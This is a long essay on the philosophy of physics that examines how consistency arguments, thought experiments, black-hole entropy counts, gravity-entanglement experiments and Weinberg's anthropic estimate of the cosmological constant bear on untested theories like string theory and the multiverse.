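Dawid (2020) maintains in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* that meta-empirical assessment discriminates between theories well enough to be a real sign of viability. To distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity this way, he has to treat descent from particle physics as the relevant feature, whereas many relativists would choose descent from general relativity. Van Dongen cites a survey of the two communities which found that string theorists inherit their outlook from particle physics and loop theorists from relativity. It seems that physicists tend to compare a new theory with past theories from the field they trained in.

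### Choosing the class before the results

Medical researchers face a similar temptation to pick the comparison that suits them, and many now publish their analysis plan before they see the data. Similarly, one could write down the conditions now and ask historians to judge which theories met them, using only papers published before each test. This would bring in forgotten theories like Georgi and Glashow's. Some hindsight would remain, because whoever writes the conditions already knows that the Higgs boson exists and that the LHC has found no superpartners.

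The LHC provides a small test because physicists stated their expectations before it started. Most particle theorists expected a Higgs boson or something in its place, and many also expected superpartners. If the class is theories that were widely expected to hold on largely theoretical grounds, one of the two succeeded, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 1/2. Nowry takes the missing superpartners as a reason to distrust the meta-inductive argument in particular. Dawid can reply that supersymmetry near 1 TeV had known rivals and that the standard model needed the Higgs mechanism but not supersymmetry. But this reply narrows the class to theories that tested physics could not do without, which excludes string theory.

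Future results can support an untested theory only if they concern theories of the same kind. Over the next two decades, experimenters hope to measure how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself, which the standard model predicts exactly. A match would be another success for the standard model at energies that experiments can reach, but physicists would still disagree about whether string theory belongs in the same class.

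## How much can consistency and thought experiments settle about quantum gravity?

Even without data on quantum gravity, physicists can check a proposed theory for consistency. It must not contradict itself, and it must agree with quantum mechanics and general relativity wherever experiments have tested them. In some well-known arguments, physicists try to draw much stronger conclusions from consistency. One argument is supposed to prove that gravity must be quantum, and a recent one derives string theory's scattering formulas from a few conditions. Like the no-lose theorem for the Higgs boson, these arguments are only as reliable as their premises, but experiments have tested few of the premises used in quantum gravity.

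### Why gravity seems to need a quantum theory

Huggett and Callender (2001), in *Why Quantize Gravity (Or Any Other Field for That Matter)?*, point out that no observation clearly conflicts with either general relativity or quantum mechanics. They cite Richard Feynman's estimate that gravity inside a hydrogen atom would shift the phase of its wave function by only 43 arcseconds in a hundred times the age of the universe. But both theories apply to the same objects. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition of two places, and general relativity has no rule for the gravity of such a particle.

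The simplest rule, which Christian Møller and Léon Rosenfeld proposed in the early 1960s, keeps gravity classical:

G_μν = (8πG / c^4) × ⟨T_μν⟩

The left side describes curvature, T_μν describes the energy and momentum of matter, and the brackets denote an average over the superposition. A particle that is equally likely to be in two places then attracts other objects as if half its mass were in each. Most physicists regard this rule, called semi-classical gravity, as a useful approximation. If it were exact, matter and spacetime would each affect the other, and it is unclear whether the equations for the two always have a joint solution.

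Requiring agreement with tested physics rules out some proposals. String theory passes one important check, since Einstein's equations follow from it at low energies. Supporters of loop quantum gravity have found it much harder to recover those equations. But two theories that differ only near the Planck scale can both pass, so this kind of check cannot choose between them.

### The Eppley-Hannah thought experiment

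In 1977 Kenneth Eppley and Eric Hannah argued that no theory could combine classical gravity with quantum matter. In quantum mechanics, a wave with a short enough wavelength to locate a particle precisely also transfers a large momentum to it. A classical gravitational wave could have a short wavelength and arbitrarily little momentum. Eppley and Hannah imagined scattering such a wave off a particle whose momentum is already known precisely, and they considered two cases.

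Suppose the wave collapses the particle's wave function to a region one wavelength wide. If the particle keeps its precise momentum, it violates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how sharply position and momentum can be defined together. If the particle obeys the principle, its momentum becomes very uncertain even though the wave delivered almost no momentum. Eppley and Hannah concluded that momentum is not conserved in this second case.

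Suppose instead that the gravitational wave does not collapse the wave function. Huggett and Callender illustrate this with an electron in a box. Jill and Ben split the box in half without looking inside, and each carries one half far away. Ben then scatters gravitational waves off whatever is in his half. He finds half of the electron's wave function if Jill has not looked in hers, and either all of it or nothing if she has. If collapse is instantaneous, Jill can signal to Ben faster than light, which relativity forbids.

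Huggett and Callender found ways to avoid the problem in both cases. The objection about momentum applies to every precise measurement of position in the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics. Physicists derive the conservation of momentum from the smooth evolution of the wave function, and a collapse interrupts that evolution. Some collapse theories do violate conservation of energy, by amounts too small for anyone to have noticed. The signal from Jill to Ben depends on collapse being instantaneous. In Hugh Everett's interpretation, all outcomes occur in separate branches of the world and the wave function never collapses, so Ben need not receive any signal.

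Mattingly (2008), in *Why Eppley and Hannah's Experiment Isn't*, adds that a wider spread of possible momenta can have the same average as before, so momentum may be conserved. He also examines Eppley and Hannah's promise that their experiment would need no more mass, space or time than the universe contains. Their detector needs springs about twenty million times weaker than the weakest Mattingly knows of, and a temperature far less than 10^-16 degrees above absolute zero. It would have the mass of a thousand galaxies within a radius of ten billion kilometres. An object of that mass is a black hole unless it is at least ten thousand times larger, so the detector would collapse. Enlarging it makes the problem worse, because its mass grows at least as fast as the square of its radius.

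One can object that an impossible apparatus may still reveal a real contradiction. Adrian Kent's *Simple Refutation of the Eppley-Hannah argument* (2018) removes the contradiction by supposing that gravity responds to the local quantum state, which reflects only those measurements that a light signal could already have reported. If Ben is a light-year from Jill, his gravitational waves scatter differently only a year after she looks. Ben can therefore observe a wave function without collapsing it, and nobody can signal faster than light.

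The argument fails as a proof because Eppley and Hannah overlooked a way classical gravity could behave. Stanford's warning about unconceived alternatives applies here, even though the claim seemed to need only logic. Kent's suggestion does not make classical gravity likely. Huggett and Callender consider the prospects for such theories dim, but they agree with Rosenfeld that only experiments could force physicists to treat gravity as quantum.

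### Page and Geilker's experiment

Don Page and C. D. Geilker tested semi-classical gravity in 1981 with a version of the Cavendish experiment, in which heavy weights attract smaller masses on a hanging bar and make it twist. They used a quantum process to choose the position of the weights. According to *Coupling Quantum Matter and Gravity* (2022), they counted gamma rays from a cobalt-60 source for 30 seconds, then walked to another table and set up the balance in one of two positions, depending on whether the count was above or below average.

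Page and Geilker assumed Everett's interpretation, in which the weights end up in one position in some branches and in the other position in the rest. Semi-classical gravity averages over all the branches, so the pulls of the two positions would cancel and the balance would not twist. In the experiment it twisted every time, as expected from the weights' observed position.

Huggett, Linnemann and Schneider (2022), in *Quantum gravity in a laboratory?*, conclude that Page and Geilker's result rules out semi-classical gravity as a fundamental theory if Everett's interpretation is right. If measurements collapse the wave function, the result may rule out nothing, because the weights are in one definite place once someone has read the counter. This is an instance of Duhem's problem, with the interpretation of quantum mechanics as the auxiliary assumption. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum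 theory?* (2026) proposes a classical model of gravity that, like Kent's, uses a local state. The model correctly implies that Page and Geilker's balance should twist.

Page and Geilker's experiment also had little chance of surprising anyone. In *Semi-quantum Gravity and Testing Gravitational Bell Non-locality* (2018), Kent argues that averaging over branches would also mix in the gravity of universes whose galaxies had formed elsewhere. Gravitational fields would then bear little relation to the matter around us, which is not what we see. The title of Page and Geilker's paper, "Indirect evidence for quantum gravity", was too strong, since nearly every theory that anyone took seriously implied the same result.

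### The entropy of black holes

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an object looks like from outside. The second law of thermodynamics implies that total entropy never decreases, but someone could apparently break it by throwing hot gas into a black hole. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the black hole has entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its horizon. Stephen Hawking then calculated that black holes emit faint thermal radiation, and its temperature fixed the constant:

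S = A / 4

Here A is the horizon's area in Planck units, each about 2.6 × 10^-70 square metres, and S is the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a horizon of about 109 square kilometres, so its entropy is about 10^77, around 10^19 times that of the Sun itself.

Nobody has measured this entropy. A black hole of that mass should have a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, and the microwave background around it is over forty million times hotter. Huggett, Linnemann and Schneider quote the philosopher Karim Thébault, who compares looking for its radiation to looking for the warmth of an ice cube in front of a nuclear explosion. Measurements of the gravitational-wave signal GW250114 showed that the total area of horizons had grown, but general relativity alone predicts this growth, so the result does not test the factor of one quarter.

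### What Strominger and Vafa counted

If a black hole has entropy, a quantum theory of gravity should identify the microscopic arrangements that the entropy counts. In January 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa did this for one kind of black hole. De Haro, van Dongen and colleagues explain the argument in *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (2019). Strominger and Vafa counted the states of a collection of D-branes, which are objects on which strings can end, when the D-branes interact weakly. They then supposed that the interactions became strong. According to a conjectured equivalence between two descriptions of the same strings, the collection then becomes a black hole. The number of states could normally change as the interactions strengthen, but supersymmetry keeps it the same.

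Textbooks usually present a slightly simpler example, with two kinds of D-brane. If there are N1 of one kind and N5 of the other, and they carry n units of momentum around a hidden circular dimension, the count gives

S = 2π × √(N1 × N5 × n)

for large n. The horizon area of the corresponding black hole, divided by four, gives exactly the same expression. If N1 and N5 are both 10 and n is 10,000, S is about 6,280, which means roughly 10^2,700 arrangements. The strength of the strings' interactions and the sizes of the hidden dimensions cancel out, so nobody could have adjusted them to make the two answers agree.

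Strominger and Vafa's black hole exists in five dimensions of space and time, is supersymmetric, and has as much charge as its mass allows, so its temperature is zero and it does not radiate. Others soon extended the method to black holes that spin, exist in four dimensions or have slightly less than the maximum charge. The black holes that astronomers observe have almost no charge. For those, string theorists can show that entropy is proportional to area, but they have not derived the factor of one quarter with the same precision. Supporters of loop quantum gravity can count states for ordinary black holes, but they get one quarter only by choosing the value of a free constant in the theory.

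### Whether matching a calculation is evidence

String theorists regard the match as one of their greatest successes, with good reason. The calculation could have given a different number, or an entropy that was not proportional to the area. Bekenstein and Hawking had arrived at the formula without using strings, by combining general relativity with quantum theory in conditions where most physicists trust both. A clear mismatch would have suggested that string theory was not a correct quantum theory of gravity.

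However, the match between string theory's count of black-hole states and the entropy formula S = A/4 compares one calculation with another. De Haro and colleagues note that string theory's accounts of black-hole entropy and Hawking radiation have not been confirmed empirically. If S = A/4 follows from general relativity and quantum theory, any consistent theory that contains both should reproduce it, even one that is false of our world. Theorists also selected the test cases, looking for black holes simple enough to allow an exact count.

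The disagreement is about how likely a wrong theory was to produce the same match, and Bayes' formula shows how much this matters. The match is a mathematical fact, so it can change a probability only because nobody knew how the count would turn out. Suppose a physicist gave string theory a 10% chance of being right, and expected a match if it was. If she thought a wrong theory this elaborate had a 50% chance of matching too, her confidence should rise to about 18%. If she put that chance at 90%, because she thought nearly any consistent theory of gravity would match, her confidence should rise only to about 11%. The 90% figure seems closer to the truth, since string theory was already known to contain general relativity at low energies. The match is therefore stronger evidence that string theory is a consistent theory of quantum gravity than that it describes our universe.

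### Anomaly cancellation

The discovery that brought so many theorists to string theory in 1984 also came from a consistency test. Some symmetries of a classical theory fail once quantum corrections are included, and physicists call such a failure an anomaly. An anomaly in a symmetry that governs a force makes the theory inconsistent, because probabilities no longer add up to one. Such anomalies can arise in theories that treat left-handed and right-handed particles differently, as nature does.

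The standard model passes a test of this kind. One of its conditions is that the electric charges in each family of particles add up to zero, counting every quark three times because quarks come in three "colours". In the late 1970s physicists knew of a third family with a tau lepton (charge -1), a neutrino that they expected to accompany it (charge 0) and a bottom quark (charge -1/3). The sum was

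-1 + 0 + 3 × (-1/3) = -2

so something was missing, and a quark with a charge of +2/3 would supply exactly the missing 2. The top quark has that charge.

Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that in string theory, anomalies in ten dimensions cancel for only very few choices of symmetry. The symmetry must have exactly 496 force carriers. The group SO(32) has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496, and E8 × E8 has 248 + 248 = 496. Nobody knew of a string theory that used E8 × E8 when Green and Schwarz did the calculation, but David Gross and three colleagues constructed one within months.

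String theory could have failed this test, since almost every symmetry fails it. If none had worked, theorists would have had to abandon these versions of the theory. But the consistency argument for the top quark was stronger. Experiments had already determined the charges of the tau and the bottom quark, so consistency implied something definite about the next particle. String theorists could pick whichever symmetry worked, and the hidden dimensions can break that symmetry in so many ways that it implies little about the particles we see.

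### Strings from Almost Nothing

In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2026) try to remove the freedom to choose a formula for the collision of two particles by asking which formulas are possible at all, a method known as the bootstrap. They use only the first approximation, in which particles exchange other particles without quantum corrections. They require that probabilities make sense, that the formula respects special relativity, and that it stays the same when certain particles in the collision swap roles.

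At very high energy, such a formula behaves like

A ≈ f(t) × (-s)^α(t)

where s is the square of the collision energy and t, which is negative in a real collision, measures how much momentum the particles exchange. The function α(t) determines how fast the amplitude rises or falls with energy. The amplitude also has a peak at each energy where the collision can produce a heavier particle. The paper proves that the size of very high peaks is proportional to sin(πα(t)), so it must vanish wherever α(t) is a negative integer. The paper calls these points Regge zeros, after the physicist Tullio Regge, and every formula that meets the basic requirements must have the ones its α(t) implies.

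To get from there to strings, Cheung and colleagues need two further assumptions:

- Ultrasoftness: as t becomes more negative, α(t) falls without limit. Collisions that exchange a lot of momentum then become rarer with energy faster than any fixed power.
- Minimal zeros: the peaks vanish only where the argument above requires it, and nowhere else.

Ultrasoftness means that there are infinitely many Regge zeros, and minimal zeros means that these determine each peak completely. Comparing two expressions for how fast the peaks grow then shows that α(t) must be a straight line and that the squared masses of the particles must be evenly spaced. One formula remains, which is Veneziano's. In it, the size of the nth peak is

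(t + 1)(t + 2) … (t + n) / n!

A similar argument gives the corresponding formula for closed strings, whose vibrations include the graviton. The paper also recovers a string formula for collisions involving five particles.

Assuming ultrasoftness excludes ordinary quantum field theory from the start, since its amplitudes cannot fall that fast. Woit is right that observed scattering gives no support for the assumption. Physicists gave up strings as a theory of the strong force partly because violent collisions between protons were much more common than such soft formulas predicted. There is some motivation for the assumption in gravity, because something has to stop the graviton amplitude from growing with energy, but a slower fall would also do that.

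The assumption of minimal zeros is harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues call it their "least conservative condition" and say that extra zeros "are not inconsistent". They give examples of formulas with the same masses and high-energy behaviour as strings but different zeros. They also show that the proof still holds with a limited number of extra zeros. The assumption is essentially a preference for the simplest formula. *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) selects the same formula by minimizing a number that describes low-energy collisions. This suggests that the string formula is mathematically special, which does not mean that it describes nature.

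Science News' *To get string theory, you need only four physics assumptions* describes string theory as the only possible theory of everything under these assumptions. This overstates the result, because the underlying paper derives formulas for particular collisions in a first approximation and does not cover the particles of the standard model or the shape of the hidden dimensions. Still, the result improves on the ordinary no-alternatives argument, which relies on nobody having found a rival. It proves that no rival exists under stated conditions, so critics can see exactly which condition to reject. A physicist who gives ultrasoftness a 30% chance, and minimal zeros a 50% chance if ultrasoftness holds, gets from the theorem a probability of only 15% for the string formula.

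### Entangling two masses through gravity

Thought experiments about quantum gravity are slowly becoming real experiments. At Chapel Hill in 1957, Feynman imagined putting a mass into a superposition and asked what its gravitational field would do. *Quantum-information methods for quantum gravity laboratory-based tests* (2024) explains that his single-mass experiment could not show that gravity is quantum, even if it succeeded.

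In 2017 two groups, one led by Sougato Bose and the other consisting of Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, independently proposed using two masses. Each would be in a superposition of two positions, so there would be four possible combinations, with different distances between the masses. While the masses wait, gravity changes the phase of each combination by

φ = G × m² × t / (ħ × d)

where m is each mass, d is the distance between them, t is the time and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For masses of 10^-14 kilograms held 200 micrometres apart for 2.5 seconds, φ is about 0.8 radians. Because the four phases differ, the masses should become entangled, meaning that neither has a quantum state of its own any more.

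Two objects cannot become entangled by exchanging only classical information, according to a theorem of quantum information theory. So if gravity acts locally between two masses through a field, and the masses become entangled, the field cannot be classical. Testing for this entanglement does not require Planck-scale energy, but it does require masses at least ten million times heavier than anything experimenters have sent along two paths at once, and those masses would have to be shielded from every other force.

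Huggett, Linnemann and Schneider found that physicists agree on what the experiment will probably show but disagree on what it would prove. Current physics allows two descriptions of gravity. One treats it as a direct force between the masses, as Newton did, and entanglement then reveals nothing about a field in between. The other includes the field as a third system, and entanglement then shows that the field is quantum.

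The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim argues in *Is it time to rethink quantum gravity?* (2023) that semi-classical gravity fails because it uses averages, and that its failures do not count against other classical theories. In his own theory, spacetime is classical but slightly random. Because of this randomness, gravity does not precisely reveal where a superposed mass is, so Ben could not read the contents of his box precisely. The randomness also makes the theory testable, because the longer superpositions survive, the more randomly gravity must fluctuate. Experimenters can therefore set a minimum for the fluctuations by measuring how long superpositions last, and a maximum by measuring how steady gravity is. *Torsion balances as operational probes of semiclassical gravity* (2026) calculates how sensitive balances like Page and Geilker's would be to such fluctuations. Oppenheim's theory also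 implies that gravity cannot entangle the two masses.

In October 2025 Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl disputed that last step for classical gravity in general. They argued in *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement* that if matter consists of quantum fields, a classical gravitational field allows matter to carry entanglement from one mass to the other. They do not claim that this contradicts the theorem, because the matter carrying the entanglement is quantum.

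*Classical Gravity Cannot Mediate Entanglement by Local Means* (2025) replies that their model contains a direct interaction between the masses, which the theorem does not cover. *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement* (2025) argues that the model produces no entanglement even under its own assumptions, and that a classical field that only switches on a quantum interaction does not carry the entanglement. On the other side, *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality* (2025) holds that what entanglement would prove depends on the theory used to interpret it. Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "mediate". The practical question is whether anything other than quantum gravity could produce the same effect. According to the second paper, other mechanisms should produce a different amount of entanglement. Experimenters could check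 this by varying the masses and distances and comparing the results with the formula for φ.

Entanglement of the predicted size would rule out semi-classical gravity, whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and would count heavily against Oppenheim's theory. It would do little to distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity, because both should reduce to the same quantum version of Newton's force at such low energies. A reliable experiment that found no entanglement would be much more surprising and would count against both theories.

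## Can one measured value test a prediction about many universes?

In 1987 Steven Weinberg used the idea of many universes to estimate the cosmological constant, even though a theory that implies universes nobody can visit seems untestable. Most physicists then expected the constant to be exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found that it was not zero, but the value they measured was lower than most observers should see if Weinberg's argument is right. Physicists still disagree about how badly the value fits, and they have only one universe for the comparison.

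### A mismatch of 120 powers of ten

Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the energy of these fluctuations should act as a cosmological constant. If physicists trust the calculation nearly up to the Planck scale, the energy density is some 120 powers of ten larger than observations allow. Other contributions, which nobody can calculate, might cancel it. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, notes that this cancellation would have to be accurate to 120 decimal places, whereas the one for the Higgs mass needs a little over thirty. The mismatch remains large even for known particles. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, explain that a particle of mass M should contribute a density of roughly M⁴, so the top quark's contribution alone exceeds what observations allow by more than fifty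 powers of ten.

The measured density of the cosmological constant is about 6 × 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, or the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms in each cubic metre. It makes up 69.3% of the universe's energy and matter makes up 30.7%, a ratio of about 2.3. This ratio is a second puzzle, because it was once almost zero and will one day be enormous. Matter thins out as space expands, but the cosmological constant does not. The two densities were equal roughly four billion years ago, not long after the Sun formed.

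### Weinberg's argument

Johannes Kepler tried to calculate the sizes of the planets' orbits from nested geometrical solids. Newton's theory later implied that no law fixes these sizes and that they result from the solar system's history. We can still explain why the Earth is at a distance where water is liquid, because there are many planets at many distances and we could not exist on one that was too hot. Weinberg proposed explaining the cosmological constant the same way. The explanation works only if there are many big bangs with different values of the constant, which some versions of inflation imply and the landscape of string theory could also supply.

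A galaxy begins as a region slightly denser than its surroundings, which gravity eventually pulls together. A positive cosmological constant pushes matter apart, and once it dominates, no new galaxies can start to form. (With a large negative constant, the universe collapses too early.) Weinberg's limit is

ρ_V < (500 / 729) × ρ_R × δ_R³

where ρ_V is the energy density of empty space, ρ_R is the density of matter when the universe first became transparent, and δ_R is the typical fraction by which a dense region exceeded the average at that time.

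A simpler estimate of the limit uses the density of matter when galaxies formed. At redshift z, matter was (1 + z)³ times as dense as it is now. Galaxies seen at z = 5 had formed when matter was 216 times as dense, so a cosmological constant of up to about 200 times the present matter density would not have prevented them from forming. Weinberg's 1987 paper put the limit at several hundred times the present density, and in 2000 he gave about 200.

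### From a limit to a probability

A limit of 200 is a great improvement on an error of 120 powers of ten, but the observed value of 2.3 is still far below that limit. If every value up to 200 were equally likely, the chance of observing 2.3 or less would be 1.1%. With a limit of 500, it would be under 0.5%.

Such a calculation treats a universe in which a handful of galaxies barely form as if it had as many observers as ours. Weighting each value by its observers gives

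P(ρ_V) = N(ρ_V) × p(ρ_V) / (the sum of the same product over all values)

where p is the share of universes with that value and N is the number of observers in one of them. In 1998 Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, took p to be constant and N to be proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. They found a broad distribution, in which 90% of observers would measure between 2% and 370% of the average value. The paper was finished before the supernova measurements were, and the values that other evidence then allowed came to between 1% and 15% of the average. Weinberg later reported that, on this method, the chance of a value as low as the measured one is 5% to 12%. He called it "a little low, but not implausibly so".

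### Better models of star formation

Martel and colleagues used a simple, pressure-free model in which each galaxy grows from a dense sphere of matter surrounded by a less dense shell. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, ran a supercomputer simulation that follows gas, stars and black holes, with constants from zero to 300 times ours. In our universe, star formation peaked 3.5 billion years after the big bang, and the expansion began to accelerate only at 7.6 billion. Most star formation was over by then, so multiplying the constant by ten makes little difference to the number of stars. The number falls noticeably only above about thirty times our value. Most observers should therefore see a much larger constant than we do.

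Sorini and colleagues used equations instead of a simulation, which let them follow star formation indefinitely into the future. In their model, 23% of the ordinary matter in our universe eventually becomes stars. The share falls below 5% only when the constant is more than a hundred times ours. The range between our value and that point is a hundred times as wide as the range below our value. They also compared their result with those of groups led by Sudoh in 2017 and Oh in 2022.

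| Calculation | Median value, as a multiple of ours | Chance of our value or less |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberg, 2000 | Not stated | 5% to 12% |
| Sudoh and colleagues, 2017 | 9 to 12 | 6.7% to 9.7% |
| Barnes and colleagues, 2018 | 45 to 59 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Oh and colleagues, 2022 | 8 to 13 | 8.2% to 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues, 2024 | 539 | 0.5% |

The estimates have not moved steadily in one direction, since the 2022 simulations fit Weinberg's prediction better than those of 2018. Part of the disagreement is about when to stop counting stars. Sudoh's group counted the stars that exist 15 billion years after the big bang, whereas in Sorini's model most stars in universes with a large cosmological constant form much later. The cutoff does not explain all of the disagreement, because stopping Sorini's model at 20.7 billion years, the cutoff Barnes's group used, raises the 0.5% only to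 0.7%. The model also does not explicitly include the energy that black holes release, which might suppress late star formation and make our value look more typical.

Weinberg hoped that the same argument would explain why the densities of empty space and matter are now so close. Sorini and colleagues find that we live at an ordinary time, when about 32% of all the stars that will ever form have already formed. But if the constant were a hundred times larger, it would take about 20 billion years for half the stars to form, and by then the density of empty space would exceed that of matter by a factor of about 10^14. Observers in such a universe would see no coincidence, so the argument explains the one we see only if it first explains why our value of the constant is so low.

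### Whether only the constant varies

All these probabilities depend on the assumptions that the constant differs between universes, for which nobody has direct evidence, and that nothing else does. The second assumption matters because Weinberg's limit is proportional to δ_R³, so a universe whose early matter was ten times as uneven could form galaxies with a constant a thousand times larger. If such universes are common, our value is even less typical.

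Martel and colleagues reply that they calculate the probability of each value of the constant given that everything else has the value we observe. That is a legitimate calculation, but if a theory allows other things to vary too, its predictions have to account for that variation. Sorini and colleagues conclude from their 0.5% that either there is no multiverse, or more than the constant varies, or one of their other assumptions is wrong, but their result doesn't show which.

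Dark energy may not be constant, if DESI's evidence that it changes holds up. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) describes a model in which the underlying cosmological constant is negative, but an axion field masks this for a time before the universe collapses in a big crunch. Such a model implies that dark energy changes, which surveys can check in our own universe.

### The flat prior

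Weinberg's group assumed that all values of the cosmological constant that allow galaxies are equally common. These values span a range so small compared with the constant's natural size that almost any smooth distribution looks flat across it. The distribution would rise or fall sharply there only if zero were a special value, and no known law makes it one. Martel and colleagues draw an analogy with the temperature of Antarctic ice, whose distribution must end at the melting point, but there is no reason to expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

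Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin called this assumption "Weinberg's conjecture" in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*. They described a field whose energy acts as the constant and whose distribution is not flat in the range that matters. Weinberg answered that the distribution is flat for a large class of such fields. So the assumption is plausible, but whether it is correct depends on unknown physics.

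*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) counts the argument among those that claim to draw a prediction from a lack of knowledge. But a lack of knowledge gives no reason to assign the flat distribution to one quantity rather than another. Sorini and colleagues get 0.5% if all energy densities are equally likely. They get 39% if the flat distribution is instead assigned to an energy scale whose fourth power is proportional to the density. They don't accept the second option as evidence, because nobody has an independent reason for it and they would be choosing it for its result.

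### Who counts as an observer

Nobody knows how to calculate the number of observers, so physicists count something else instead. Barnes and colleagues note that their model contains nothing as detailed as "ants, dolphins or astronomers". They tried three rules, in which observers appear five billion years after their star forms, at any time while it shines steadily, or in proportion to the heavy elements available for planets. With universes weighted by mass, the probability stayed between 1.9% and 2.5%.

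The size of the smallest object that can produce astronomers matters more. Martel and colleagues found that the cosmological constants allowed by observations in the 1990s were 1% to 4% of the average if a large galaxy is enough, and 3% to 15% if life needs a whole group of galaxies. The 2026 axion model depends only on whether a universe permits intelligent life, not on how many observers it contains, partly because observers have memories and talk to each other, which makes it unclear how many to count.

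### The measure problem

In most theories of inflation the multiverse is infinite, and so is each universe in it. Infinitely many observers then see each value of the constant that allows life, so the fraction who see a given value is infinity divided by infinity. Such a fraction depends on the order of counting. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if one lists them as 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., but only a third are even if one lists them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., although every number still appears exactly once. Physicists call a rule for taking such fractions a measure.

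De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) state in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* that the distribution predicted by Weinberg's argument depends on how one cuts off the infinite volume. Barnes and colleagues show how large the effect is. Instead of weighting by mass, they tried counting only the region that can still influence one chosen point in the future, or only the part of that region that light from the point could reach and return from. A large cosmological constant shrinks these regions, so it reduces the number of observers counted even if it hardly affects the stars. The chance of a value no larger than ours rises from about 2% to between 73% and 93%.

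They warn that this success is no reason to adopt either rule, because a suitable measure can make any value of the constant almost certain. They also ask how two measures could give different predictions if a theory already specified everything that happens at every place and time. Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel and I-Sheng Yang are more permissive in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007). They treat a measure like any other hypothesis and reject measures that conflict with observation, including one that implies typical observers are chance fluctuations in the very early universe. The two positions are compatible if physicists keep track of which data they used to choose a measure. Someone who picks a measure because it gives the right cosmological constant can no longer cite the constant as evidence for the multiverse.

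### Are we typical?

Even with a measure, a probability distribution over observers predicts what we should observe only if we are typical, an assumption Vilenkin calls the principle of mediocrity. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) object that we could easily be atypical. Suppose one theory of life implies that vast numbers of intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another implies that there are none. Nobody would reject the first merely because it makes humans a minority. Hartle and Srednicki propose comparing theories by the probability that our data occur at least once somewhere.

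Bousso and his colleagues reply that this would end experimental science. If a theory gives a certain result a probability p in one laboratory, the chance that at least one of N laboratories gets it is

1 - (1 - p)^N

If a result has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in any given laboratory, the chance that at least one of ten thousand laboratories obtains it is above 99.99%. In a large enough universe, every possible result occurs in some laboratory, so no result counts against any theory. Don Page argues in *Typicality Defended* (2007) that a theory's probabilities for all the things we might observe must add up to one. A theory in which most observers see something else therefore gives our own observation a low probability. Page agrees that a theory is not proved wrong just because it makes us atypical.

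The laboratory argument is convincing for ordinary experiments, but it leaves open which group we should be typical of. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Hartle and Srednicki attach an explicit typicality assumption to each theory and test the two together. They note that assuming we are typical only of observers with exactly our data explains those data best, but trivially. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that different combinations of assumptions can lead to the same prediction, in which case we cannot use an observation to choose between them. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends a modest version of typicality, in which scientists must assume that their repeated measurements are typical of what they study, but can discover that they were wrong. With only one universe to observe, however, nobody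 can repeat the measurement.

### What one value can do

Weinberg stated how his argument could fail. Galaxy counts published in 1986 suggested that the cosmological constant made up about 10% of the universe's energy, and perhaps none of it. He wrote in 1987 that if such counts ruled out a constant within a factor of 10 or 100 of his limit, anthropic reasoning (arguing from the existence of observers) would not explain why the constant is small. The counts turned out to be misleading. The value found in 1998 is about 100 times smaller than the limit, so it only just passes his test.

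Martel and colleagues similarly held that the argument would fail if the constant were more than 100 times smaller than the average. Their own table gives such a value a 2.8% chance even if their assumptions are all true. In *Anthropic predictions*, Vilenkin accepts that a true theory can fail such a test by chance, but argues that a statistical prediction can still be falsified at a stated level of confidence. If physicists had agreed beforehand to reject any model that gave a value as small as ours or smaller a chance below 5%, Weinberg's figures would pass, and those of Barnes's and Sorini's groups would not.

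How much a single value supports the multiverse also depends on the rival explanation. Suppose the rival is that some unknown law fixes the constant, and that each of the 120 powers of ten below its natural size is equally likely. The constant then has a 1 in 120 chance, or 0.8%, of falling in the power of ten just below the measured value. On the calculations behind Weinberg's 5% to 12%, the multiverse gives that interval a chance of roughly 4% to 10%, so the measurement should make the multiverse about five to twelve times as probable, relative to the rival, as it was before. On Sorini's calculation the chance is a little under 0.5%, so the same measurement counts slightly against the multiverse. The difference comes entirely from the theory of how stars form.

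Lee Smolin objects that the successful part of the argument needs neither observers nor other universes. Galaxies exist, so the cosmological constant cannot be large enough to prevent them. He is right about that limit, but the claim that the constant should not be far below it does depend on a population of universes. Physicists can protect this second claim from a bad result by changing the prior or the measure. Martel and colleagues concede that a likely value would support the idea of many universes but could not confirm it, because astronomers see only one. They expected advances in fundamental physics to settle the matter.

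*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), the tenth paper in a series, tries to overcome the shortage of data. Whether our constants are probable in a multiverse depends on which conditions life needs. If astronomers eventually learn where life does and does not arise, they can check whether life needs the conditions that would make our constants typical. The paper counts the many aspects of habitability as nearly independent predictions, but they are less independent than that because they all use the same assumptions about priors and typicality. They would still be tests whose results nobody knows yet.

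## What separates justified patience from unfalsifiability?

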